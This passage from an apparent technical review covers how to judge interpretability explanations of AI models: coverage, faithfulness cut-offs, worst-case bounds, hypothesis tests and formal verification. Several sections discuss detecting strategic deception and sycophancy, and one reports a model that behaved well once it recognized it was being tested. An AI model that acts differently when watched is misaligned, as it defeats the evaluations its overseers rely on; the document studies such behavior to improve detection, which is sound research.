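| Chance that the mechanism is in the examined part | Chance of recognizing it there | Probability that it exists after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 7.2% |
| 94% | 50% | 5.6% |
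| 94% | 100% | 0.7% |
| 99.1% | 100% | 0.1% |

The search provides little evidence if it has only 30 percent coverage. At 94 percent coverage, it provides strong evidence if researchers recognize every mechanism they look at, but it loses most of its value if they would miss half of them.

Sparse dictionaries tend to omit rare concepts, such as many of the London boroughs, so a rarely active mechanism is more likely than a common one to be in the unexplained part of the model. A coverage score of 94 percent therefore doesn't mean that a dangerous mechanism has a 94 percent chance of being in the explained part.

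Recognizing deception is no easier. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical safety team that examines the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behavior, finds none that contributes to deception, and declares the model safer. But a feature that the team never examined, because its description looked harmless, could still contribute. To measure how often a method recognizes deception, researchers need to test it on known cases. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that they lack such cases. For example, a model instructed to play a deceptive character may only be following instructions. Without examples of real strategic deception, researchers can't put a reliable number in the second column of the table.

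Failing to find a mechanism in a replacement model is even weaker evidence that the original model lacks it. Barez and colleagues note that two networks can produce the same outputs by different computations, so the original model can have a mechanism that the replacement lacks. They recommend stating exactly which parts the search covered, for instance by saying that researchers found no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10 percent of attribution scores.

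*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a post by an interpretability researcher, asks whether understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 percent of a model would be enough to rule out deception. One reader replied that developers who understood 99.9 percent could run only that part, so any deception circuit in the remaining 0.1 percent would never run. This is a good argument because developers would remove the unexplained part instead of assuming that it is harmless.

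Other readers objected that current explanations cover much less than 99.9 percent, even of the small parts of models they address. They also objected that a sparse dictionary's reconstruction might carry information that nobody has understood, for example in the exact strengths of its features or in features whose labels are wrong. The explained part would then include some of the mechanisms that developers meant to leave out. Leaving out the unexplained part would also considerably degrade the model's performance at present. Even for the 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement model matched the original's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts when they left out the error nodes.

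A claim to have removed a behavior is also a claim of absence. If a developer ablates a deception circuit and the deception stops, the developer has shown that the circuit contributed to it. To conclude that the model can no longer deceive, the developer must also rule out backups like those in GPT-2 small, which became active only after researchers removed the main attention heads.

### Circuits for refusal and sycophancy

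Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested circuits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for two safety-relevant behaviors, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Earlier researchers had found directions in activation space that control each behavior. The refusal direction, for example, is the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu call the amount of activation along such a direction its coordinate.

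The study looks for two kinds of circuits. A reconstruction circuit consists of earlier connections that produce the coordinate, and a transmission circuit consists of later connections that carry the effect of steering to the output. Each search compares a clean run with a corrupted run. Recovery is the normalized faithfulness score, with the corrupted run as the baseline. Necessity is 1 minus the score with the circuit removed, so values near 100 percent are good for both measures. Like *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, the study calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85 percent.

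| Circuit | Clean run | Corrupted run | Connections | Recovery | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, reconstruction | Harmful prompt | Same prompt, refusal direction removed | 699 | 98.8% | 93.9% |
| Refusal, transmission | Steered away from refusal | Not steered | 8,000 | 87.1% | 99.7% |
| Sycophancy, reconstruction | Sycophantic instruction | Same run, with the coordinate from the opposite instruction | 14,656 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
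| Sycophancy, transmission | Steered away from sycophancy | Not steered | 2,998 | 91.6% | 99.7% |
| Sycophancy, input to output | Sycophantic instruction | Opposite instruction | 9,776 | 16.9% | 101.1% |
| Sycophancy, input to output | Sycophantic instruction | Opposite instruction | 99,979 | 76.8% | 100.2% |

The reconstruction circuit for refusal contains only 0.27 percent of the candidate connections, and both of its scores are above 90 percent on 64 new prompts. But its recovery score measures how much of the refusal coordinate returns after researchers have deleted the refusal direction from every layer. Both endpoints of that score use the same harmful prompt, so it doesn't show how the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. Testing that would require a harmless request for the corrupted run. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu chose the name "reconstruction circuit" because the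 circuit may not be the one that normally forms the coordinate from the prompt.

Their evidence that the coordinate matters for refusal is strong. They ablated a separate set of 3,000 highly ranked connections, which lowered the model's log-odds of refusing from 4.94 to −9.73. Ablating random sets of connections left it at about 4.6. When they kept the 3,000 connections ablated but restored the coordinate at layer 15, the log-odds rose to 4.10, recovering 94 percent of the loss. This supports the claim that the coordinate carries most of the refusal signal these connections affect. They don't claim that all refusal in the model depends on a single direction.

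The steering results for sycophancy would have been misleading by themselves, because a reader might conclude from them that the steering direction and its circuit explain the behavior. Steering lowered the average sycophancy score, which another model assigned on a scale from 0 to 100, from 80.2 to 38.7. When the steering could act only through the 2,998 connections of the transmission circuit, the score was almost the same, 39.4, while a random set of connections transmitted almost none of the effect.

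Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu then tested how much the direction contributes when the sycophancy comes from an instruction instead of steering. They measured how strongly the model preferred stored sycophantic answers to normal ones, and replaced parts of its activations at layer 20 with those from a run with the opposite instruction. Replacing only the coordinate along the direction removed 30 percent of the instruction's effect. Replacing everything except that coordinate removed 49 percent, and replacing the complete state removed 81 percent. A monitor that tracked only this direction would therefore miss much of what produces sycophancy in normal use, although steering along it works well. They warn that mistaking a steering circuit for the model's natural mechanism could lead to unreliable monitoring and edits.

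The fifth row of the table shows how testing only removal can mislead. Ablating the 9,776 connections lowered the sycophancy score from 82 to 20, so the circuit passes the necessity test perfectly. But when only those connections kept their clean activations, the score was 27. These connections are necessary for the sycophancy, but they produce little of it without many others. A circuit ten times as large did much better on this second test.

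The 85 percent criterion was also a poor guide to behavior. The largest sycophancy circuit recovered 76.8 percent, so it failed the criterion. Yet with only this circuit intact, the model's answers scored 75 for sycophancy, compared with 81 for the full model and 23 for the corrupted one, so about 91 percent of the difference in behavior remained. In another experiment, a refusal circuit with 10,699 connections recovered 71.1 percent of the difference in the refusal logits but only 30 percent of the difference in how often the model refused when it wrote freely. The two recovery scores come from different metrics, so the comparison is rough, but it still shows why researchers should check a safety-relevant circuit by letting the model write full answers.

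These results all come from one model, and some of the tests were small. For example, the scores for the 9,776 connections are based on 32 questions. The researchers also note that their search method returns one high-scoring circuit when there may be many.

### The defense of partial explanations

Some researchers think the field should worry less about how complete an explanation is and more about whether it is useful. The fullest recent statement of this view is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains why it no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda (2025) makes the same case in a talk about his team's work, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

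The DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it noticed one. When Anthropic researchers derived a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The DeepMind team stresses that this method worked even though the researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model.

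The example convincingly illustrates the distinction between presence and absence. Misaligned behavior had seemed absent when the rate was 0 percent, but the intervention showed that the model could still produce it. If the rate had stayed at 0 percent, the researchers still could not have concluded that the model was safe, because subtracting the direction removed only part of its awareness of being tested. The 8 percent isn't a reliable estimate of the model's behavior outside tests either. It could be too low because some awareness remained, and the DeepMind team notes that an intervention's side effects can be hard to distinguish from the behavior researchers want to reveal.

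The team's experience with sparse autoencoders is another argument against relying on coverage. It spent much of 2024 improving measures such as the loss recovered at a given sparsity, without knowing what level of error would be good enough or what a lower error would make possible. It learned more by trying the autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders were useful, though, for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. The team concludes that people should judge even attempts at complete reverse engineering by their results on tasks, not by approximation error.

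Success on a task can also mislead, as the team acknowledges. A lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly reasons about lying could do very well on a benchmark and still fail to detect strategic deception. Success on a task is therefore good evidence for using a method on similar cases, but weak evidence that the method misses nothing.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) defend a similar standard in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They want researchers to judge explanations by the decisions those explanations make possible, and they argue that even partial insights can rule out hypotheses and guide the design of a fix. Under their tests, a method should outperform simpler ones such as prompting and fine-tuning, and an intervention should change the target behavior while leaving unrelated behavior intact. An incomplete explanation can pass all these tests. But Orgad and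 colleagues concede that verifying that a model has no dangerous mechanisms remains a largely unsolved problem, even when the model's weights are public.

These arguments apply when something other than the explanation checks the result. Researchers can use a partial explanation to find a failure and then reproduce it in the model's behavior, as Anthropic did. They can also use it to design a repair and then test the repaired model. If a prediction based on it fails, they learn that the explanation was wrong. But these arguments don't justify treating the explanation itself as proof that a model is safe, because there is then no separate check on what the explanation leaves out.

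Partial explanations can also help catch dangerous cases that behavioral tests miss. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* recommends this use because the two methods may fail in different cases, though it doubts that interpretability can prove the absence of deception. Suppose behavioral tests miss 20 percent of dangerous cases and a monitor of the model's activations misses 30 percent. If the failures are independent, only 6 percent of cases get past both. But if every case that gets past the tests also gets past the monitor, the combination still misses 20 percent. This could happen with prompts in disguised wording, which may be missing from both the behavioral tests and the data used to build the monitor.

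## Worst-case bounds and statistical tests

An average score can hide a failure that occurs only when a rare trigger appears. Several groups therefore replace the average with a limit on how often or how badly an explanation can fail, or with a formal test of a stated hypothesis. The strongest guarantees so far cover only small models or narrow sets of inputs.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose researchers draw n prompts independently from some distribution, and an explanation predicts the model's answer on every one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. With 95 percent confidence, the result rules out every p for which this chance is below 0.05. The largest remaining failure rate is

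p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If 100 sampled prompts produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 percent. For a model that answers a million prompts a day, lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about three million sampled prompts with no failures.

The limit holds only for the distribution the prompts came from. If that distribution never produces the trigger phrase, an explanation can hold on a million prompts and still fail every time someone types the phrase. Similarly, a thousand IOI sentences built from one template support a claim about that template with other names, but not about other wordings.

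### Searching for the worst cases

Researchers can also measure how badly a circuit fails on its worst inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this for the IOI, docstring and Greater-Than circuits. They replaced activations outside each circuit with activations from another prompt and measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's. They tested a million pairs of input and replacement prompts for each task. In one version, they matched the two prompts as the original datasets did, for instance by using the same place and object in both IOI sentences. In the other, they paired prompts freely.

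| Circuit | Pairing | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Worst case | Worst case, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 15.5 |
| IOI | Free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 5.6 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 9.2 |
| Docstring | Free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 5.6 |
| Greater-Than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 8.5 |
| Greater-Than | Free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 3.1 |

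With matched prompts, the IOI circuit's worst divergence is 15 times its average, and the prompts that cause such failures look ordinary. In a sentence about Stephen and Jacob that ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to", GPT-2 small predicts "Stephen", while the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob". The circuit did especially badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. But sentences about a basketball also appear repeatedly among the worst cases, so romantic contexts can't explain all the failures. Zhang and colleagues later found heads that read the object in the sentence, which makes it more plausible that the circuit lacks something related to objects.

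The results with free pairing are harder to interpret. Seven of the ten worst docstring cases used the same replacement prompt, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit usually predicted "file" in these cases, although the function it was completing had no such parameter. This may mean the circuit lacks something important, but replacement activations can also push a model toward a wrong answer, as they did with the athletes' sports. The researchers defend free pairing for the IOI task by pointing out that the published explanation gives the place and object no role, so changing them should do no harm. This is a fair test of the published explanation, but it is stricter than the test the circuit was originally meant to pass.

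A circuit can diverge widely from the model and still give the same most likely answer, as it did in all ten of the worst Greater-Than cases with free pairing. The divergence was high because the prompt contained a late year, such as 1694, which leaves few valid completions, while the replacement prompt contained a year ending in 01, which leaves almost all of them.

Sampling finds only the worst case in the sample, and an optimized search might find a worse one. The million matched pairs were independent, so by the reasoning behind 3/n, we can be 95 percent confident that at most about three in a million pairs from the same distribution exceed the worst divergence found. For free pairing, the researchers combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacements. They suggest counting these million overlapping pairs as only 1,000 independent samples, which raises the limit to three in a thousand. Both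 limits apply to a dataset with just eight different objects.

### Null hypotheses for circuits

A worst case shows where a circuit fails, but not whether its overall results differ from those of an ideal circuit by more than chance. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, designed three strict tests for this. Each starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the researchers keep unless the data contradict it:

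- **Equivalence** tests whether the circuit preserves the behavior. The null hypothesis is that the circuit does better than the full model on about half of the prompts (between 40 and 60 percent).
- **Independence** tests whether the behavior is localized in the circuit. The null hypothesis is that, once the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's scores are statistically independent of the full model's scores.
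- **Minimality** tests whether every connection matters. The null hypothesis for each connection is that removing it changes the score more than removing an irrelevant connection would, in at least 90 percent of comparisons. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, the researchers add random paths to the circuit.

The null hypotheses describe an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes when the data do not contradict them. The first row of the table covers two circuits in transformers compiled from known programs, and the other rows cover circuits in trained models.

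| Circuit | Prompts on which the circuit beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Same scores | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

Shi and colleagues count the docstring circuit as minimal in their main results, but their appendix lists it among the circuits that fail the minimality test, with fewer than half of its connections distinguishable from irrelevant ones.

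The equivalence test depends only on which of the two scores is higher, not on the size of the difference. A circuit whose logit difference is 0.01 too low on every prompt would fail, while one that is 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest would pass. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is a poor approximation.

Passing can also be weak evidence, because a small sample may contain too little data to reject the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real flaw. The induction circuit, the only one from a trained model to pass the independence test, had a dataset of just 40 text sequences. A developer who wants a circuit to pass could improve its chances by testing it on fewer prompts.

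The minimality results are more useful because they show what to cut. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the IOI circuit's connections and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's without making either circuit noticeably less faithful. But the test removes one connection at a time, so backup connections can wrongly appear unnecessary.

Two other tests are more flexible, and a circuit passes them only if the null hypothesis is rejected. In one, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is not reliably better than random circuits. In the other, it is that removing the circuit does not reliably do more damage than removing random ones. Shi and colleagues used 100 random circuits to test whether the published circuit would beat at least 90 percent of all such circuits. At their 5 percent significance level, it had to beat at least 96 of the 100. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits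 were more faithful than even random circuits with 90 percent as many connections as the full model.

When Shi and colleagues ran the removal test with activations from related prompts, ablating only the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

### Components that a search missed

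The tests above take a circuit as given. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) try to bound how important the components missed by a search could be. They estimate the effect of every component with attribution patching, the gradient method that EAP applies to connections, because checking each one directly is often impossible. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position, each of which would require its own run. But the estimates can miss important components, for instance when their direct and indirect effects nearly cancel.

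Their diagnostic works as follows:

1. Set aside the components with the highest estimates, such as the top 1,024.
2. Repeatedly choose a random subset of the others, replace their activations with ones from another prompt, and measure the change in the output.
3. For each component, compare the average change from subsets that include it with the average change from subsets that don't. The difference estimates the component's own effect.
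4. Find the smallest effect θ for which a statistical test rejects, for every remaining component, the hypothesis that its effect is θ or more.

The diagnostic produces a statement such as "with 99 percent confidence, no component outside the top 1,024 has an effect above θ". It takes much less compute than testing the remaining components individually, because every run provides information about all of them. Kramár and colleagues tried it on Pythia-12B. In a case where the search had missed a component with a large effect, the upper limit on the remaining effects came close to that effect fairly early, while in a case without such a component it kept falling as they added samples.

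The diagnostic assumes that the effects of components roughly add up, which is not true of components that back each other up. Suppose either of two heads can produce a logit difference of 4 on its own, and each random subset includes 1 percent of the components. Replacing one head matters only if the subset also includes the other, so the estimated effect of each head is about 0.01 · 4 = 0.04. The limit could therefore be close to zero even though the two heads together control the whole behavior. A small θ shows that no single missing component matters much, but the missing components could still matter as a group.

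### Whether the same circuit would come out again

Search algorithms can also return a different circuit when researchers change a few of their example prompts. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that this won't happen to the parts they certify. Their method randomly deletes examples from the dataset, runs the search on what is left, and repeats this many times. They certify a component as part of the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and as not part of it if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise they abstain, which leaves the component out.

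With high confidence, a certified decision holds for any combination of up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down,

and p is the probability of deleting each example. To see where this comes from, suppose someone edits r examples. A run that happens to delete all of them gives the same circuit as before, and this has probability p^r. The edits can therefore change the component's share of runs by at most 1 − p^r. A share above τ stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − p^r) is at least 0.5, and solving for r gives the formula.

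With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. If the dataset has 100 examples, each search uses only about ten of them. Deleting half of the examples instead of 90 percent would give r = 0, which is no guarantee. The guarantee therefore requires many repeated searches, each based on a small part of the data.

Discarding unstable parts improved the circuits in practice. For example, it removed a neuron that responds to birds from the circuit for recognizing crocodiles. Anani and colleagues report up to 56 percent higher accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images. They also report circuits for GPT-2 small that have up to 80 percent fewer connections and are at least as accurate.

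However, the guarantee covers only the circuit's stability, not its correctness. If every crocodile photo also showed water, a neuron that detects water could be certified as part of the crocodile circuit. An algorithm that ignored the data and always returned the same ten neurons would be perfectly stable. If an algorithm missed a backup head in nearly every run, the method would certify that the head is not part of the circuit.

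### Guarantees for every input in a region

A different guarantee concerns how a given circuit behaves. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a circuit C input-robust on a region Z if, with everything outside C fixed at a chosen value,

‖C(z) − M(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in Z.

Here C(z) and M(z) are the outputs of the circuit and the full model, and δ is the largest difference the researchers will accept. The region typically consists of a few images and every image within a small distance of them, such as versions with slightly different pixel values. The region contains infinitely many inputs, so testing a sample cannot establish the property.

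To prove that a circuit is input-robust, Hadad and colleagues build a larger network that contains the full model and a copy of the circuit side by side, with the same input going to both. A program called a verifier then calculates the range of values that each part of this network could take over the whole region. If the range for the difference between the two outputs stays within δ, the circuit is input-robust. The calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones, so a verifier may fail to confirm a circuit that does have the property. To find a circuit, the researchers start with the full model and remove parts one at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier confirms that the remaining circuit is still input-robust.

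They tested this on image classifiers from standard verification benchmarks. The parts were neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and, for the other datasets, convolutional filters, which detect local patterns in an image. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked δ only on sampled images.

| Dataset | Parts, sampled check | Robust, sampled check | Time, sampled check | Parts, verified | Time, verified |
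|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 50 min |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 3 min |

All the verified circuits are robust by construction, and they are only slightly larger than the circuits that passed the sampled check, most of which failed on some input close to the images. A sampled check is therefore a poor substitute for verification, even on a tiny region, but verification took thousands of times as long.

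Hadad and colleagues also verified circuits against every replacement value that the rest of the network could produce on inputs from a region. This partly answers the objection that the choice between zero and mean ablation is arbitrary. Only 33 to 63 percent of the circuits found with either method passed this test. Finding circuits that passed took up to 90 minutes on average.

Combining the two guarantees can also strengthen a claim of minimality. Removing parts one at a time can stop while the circuit still contains unnecessary parts. Suppose three parts output x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the network combines them with XOR, so the two equal values cancel and the result is x₂. Removing either copy of x₁ changes the result, so both seem necessary, but removing both leaves it unchanged. Hadad and colleagues prove that such cases can't arise when a circuit must satisfy both guarantees and the allowed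 replacement values meet certain conditions, because adding parts to a valid circuit then never makes it invalid.

The main weakness is that the region is small. Rewording a prompt changes a language model's input far more than slightly changing pixel values changes an image, so a guarantee for inputs very close to one prompt would not cover most rewordings. A circuit can also choose the other answer and still meet the definition when the model's preference is smaller than the tolerance δ. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models.

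### Proofs as a measure of understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove how accurate a model is over its entire input distribution and use the proof to grade their explanation of it. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92 percent accuracy.

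Without understanding the model, the researchers can find its exact accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences, but this makes for a very long proof. Their explanation allows shorter proofs. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, and it copies the numbers it attends to. Because its output is a weighted average, the researchers can prove that the model handles a sequence correctly by checking only related sequences with at most three different numbers. To shorten the proof further, they summarize parts of the model in simpler terms and assume the worst about the remainder.

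| Proof | Computing steps | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Further simplification | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with a cruder method for bounding sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The unexplained dimensions are the values that researchers would still have to read off the model even if the structure they assume is correct. Shorter proofs generally had fewer of them, so a shorter proof indicates that the researchers understood more of the model's structure. The tightness of the bound (how close the proven accuracy comes to the true accuracy) measures how well their simplified account fits the model. For example, one simplification treats the head's preference for larger numbers as a single pattern. At the same proof length, models that fit this pattern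 more closely tended to have tighter bounds.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on what makes a good mechanistic explanation, presents compact proofs as a way to assess both the accuracy and the simplicity of any causal explanation. But a loose bound may result from a weak proof technique instead of a poor explanation. In the last two rows of the table, a better method for bounding sums doubled the proven accuracy without reducing the number of unexplained dimensions.

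Unexplained noise loosens the bound because a proof has to allow for all the errors pointing in the most harmful direction. Suppose a model's logit difference in favor of the right answer is 4, and an explanation leaves out 100 small terms that each change this by 0.1 in either direction. If their signs are random and independent, they typically add up to about 0.1 · √100 = 1, which is too small to change the answer. In the worst case they add up to 10, so the proof can't guarantee the answer.

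Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in their tiny models. When they simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the accuracy they could prove became trivial. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. They leave to future work the option of reasoning about typical errors instead of worst-case ones, which would give up the guarantee. Current explanations of language models, such as those built from transcoders, leave out much more, so a worst-case proof based on them would almost certainly give only a trivial bound.

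## Where to set an acceptance threshold

Worst-case guarantees are not yet possible for large language models, so anyone who wants to act on an explanation of one has to decide whether imperfect scores are good enough. Several papers use a cut-off, but they justify it by the size of a circuit or the readability of a graph, and none discusses the consequences of accepting a wrong explanation.

### The cut-offs in use

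The best-known cut-off is 85 percent of the performance gap between corrupted and normal prompts. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* used it in 2024 to compare search algorithms on GPT-2 small. The aim was to find circuits that contain 1 to 2 percent of the model's 32,491 connections (about 325 to 650) and recover at least 85 percent of the model's performance. The paper doesn't derive either figure. The exact cut-off mattered little because the paper compared circuits of many sizes, from 30 connections to 1,000 or more.

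The figure matters more in the 2026 study by Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, who cite the earlier paper and use 85 percent to decide whether a circuit for refusal or sycophancy is faithful. One of their refusal circuits has 8,699 connections and recovers 84.87 percent, while a larger version has 10,699 and recovers 85.61 percent. Only the larger one counts as faithful, although a difference of 0.74 percentage points would hardly change anyone's opinion of them.

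Attribution graphs have their own cut-offs, which determine how much of the graph researchers keep.

| Source | Cut-off | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 80% of node influence, 98% of edge influence | Keep the important paths in a graph small enough to read |
| Hanna and Ameisen | The same, following the earlier paper | Visualization |
| Birardi and Paulo | 95% of cumulative node influence | Reduce each graph to 200–700 features for experiments in bulk |

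These percentages are not directly comparable. Birardi and Paulo started from graphs that a public tool had already pruned with thresholds of 80 percent for nodes and 85 percent for edges, so their 95 percent is probably a share of the influence that remained after pruning.

All of these thresholds are conventions. Using them to draw a readable graph is harmless, but a reader could easily mistake "80 percent of influence" for a standard of evidence.

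The choice of threshold also affects what the explanation contains. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned the same graphs with nine combinations of node and edge thresholds. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared only 33 percent of their combined edges in Gemma-2-2B and 35 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. Parekh deliberately chose contrasting combinations, such as keeping few nodes but many edges, so small adjustments would probably change less. But tightening or loosening both thresholds together also changes the circuit. In a test with three settings, one of them the usual 80 and 98 percent, only 2.5 percent of the edges survived all three, and 73 percent survived only the loosest.

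Developers face the same problem when they cite interpretability evidence in a system card, the document they publish about a model's abilities and risks. Readers should check whether the card includes a completeness figure and which claim the figure supports. Some claims, such as the result of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 safety test described earlier, don't need one because they hold however little of the model the researchers understood. But developers who report finding no deceptive mechanism would have to say how much of the model they searched.

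### What a threshold has to specify

A pass mark of 85 percent means little without the metric. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* used the logit difference for three of its six tasks and the difference between probabilities for the other three. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the full model has a logit difference of 4 on normal prompts and 0 on corrupted ones. For a logit difference d, the difference between the two probabilities is

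(e^d − 1) / (e^d + 1).

The full model has a logit difference of 4 and a probability difference of 0.964. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.4 recovers 85 percent of the logit difference and 97 percent of the probability difference. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.31 recovers 58 percent of the logit difference and 85 percent of the probability difference. With a threshold of 85 percent, the first circuit passes on both metrics, but the second passes only on probability difference.

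Anyone setting a threshold also has to specify the ablation method and what counts as a circuit. Changing the ablation method can turn a high score into a low one. The definition of a circuit also affects the score. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu selected the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, which recovered 97.9 percent of the activation along one sycophancy direction but did not form complete paths from the input. When they required complete paths, even the largest circuit they tested recovered only 77.1 percent.

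The choice of prompts also matters. For a task in which GPT-2 small names a word's category, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* kept only the 198 prompts on which the model gave the right answers at least 0.1 more probability than the wrong ones. This is reasonable for studying how the model succeeds, but a circuit that passes on these prompts has not been tested on those where the model only slightly favors the right answers.

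A score also has to be compared with a floor, which is the score an uninformative explanation would get. Random circuits and constant guesses can serve as floors, and they sometimes score surprisingly well. Birardi and Paulo ran their swap experiments in four subject areas. In three of them, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labeled features did, although the random features did not steer the model toward any particular new answer. A threshold based on suppression alone would therefore have favored the random features.

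A ceiling shows how high the score could go. Parekh copied the activations of a circuit's nodes from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output shifted toward that answer. The average shift was 19.4 for nodes from the edges that survived every pruning setting, 6.8 for the same number of random nodes, and 34.2 for all nodes that survived any setting. The 19.4 is 57 percent of the ceiling. Measured from the random floor, it is

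(19.4 − 6.8) / (34.2 − 6.8) = 46 percent.

Both percentages are more informative than the raw shift, and a report should say which one it uses.

Averages should also be reported with their uncertainty. The refusal circuit that recovered 85.61 percent refused 90.6 percent of 64 harmful prompts when the model wrote freely, compared with 98.4 percent for the full model. Another circuit scored slightly higher, at 86.50 percent, but refused only 12 of 16 prompts, while the full model refused all 16. This doesn't establish that the second circuit is worse, because 12 out of 16 is compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from about 48 to 93 percent. Even for the first circuit, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 82.8 to 96.9 percent, so 64 prompts are too few to establish whether its refusal rate is above 85 percent. An acceptance threshold should apply to the lower end of such an interval,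 and there should also be a limit on the share of prompts that may fall far below the average.

How much of the model may remain unexplained depends on whether the claim is about the presence of a mechanism, its absence or a particular answer, and on which outputs the claim covers. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of a model, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the most likely next tokens in the model's output distribution. A claim about those tokens may therefore need a much smaller circuit than a claim about the whole distribution, which includes rare outputs.

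### Deriving a threshold from the cost of error

The cost of a mistake can determine how confident someone should be before acting on an explanation. Let p be the probability that the explanation is right, G the gain from acting on a right one and L the loss from acting on a wrong one. Acting is worthwhile on average if p · G is greater than (1 − p) · L, which means

p > L / (L + G).

If the loss from accepting a wrong explanation equals the gain from accepting a correct one, a probability above 50 percent that the explanation is correct is enough. The threshold rises to 95 percent if the loss is 19 times the gain, and to 99 percent if it is 99 times the gain. Someone who edits a small classifier and then retests it risks little more than wasted work. A developer who releases a model because an explanation seemed to show that it was safe could lose far more than the release was worth.

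This formula gives a threshold for the probability that an explanation is right, but a faithfulness score of 0.95 doesn't mean that the explanation has a 95 percent chance of being right. To convert a score into a probability, researchers would need to know how often explanations with that score are right. They can measure this in models with planted mechanisms, though results from tiny models may not carry over to large ones.

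### Explanations produced in bulk

The conversion also depends on how many of the proposed explanations are right to begin with. Suppose an automated system proposes 1,000 explanations, of which 100 are right. The cut-off passes 90 percent of the right ones and 5 percent of the wrong ones. It therefore accepts

100 · 0.90 = 90 right explanations and 900 · 0.05 = 45 wrong ones.

A third of the 135 accepted explanations are false, although the cut-off rejects 95 percent of the wrong proposals. With the same cut-off, the result changes greatly with the quality of the proposals:

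| Right among 1,000 proposals | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | False share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 85% |

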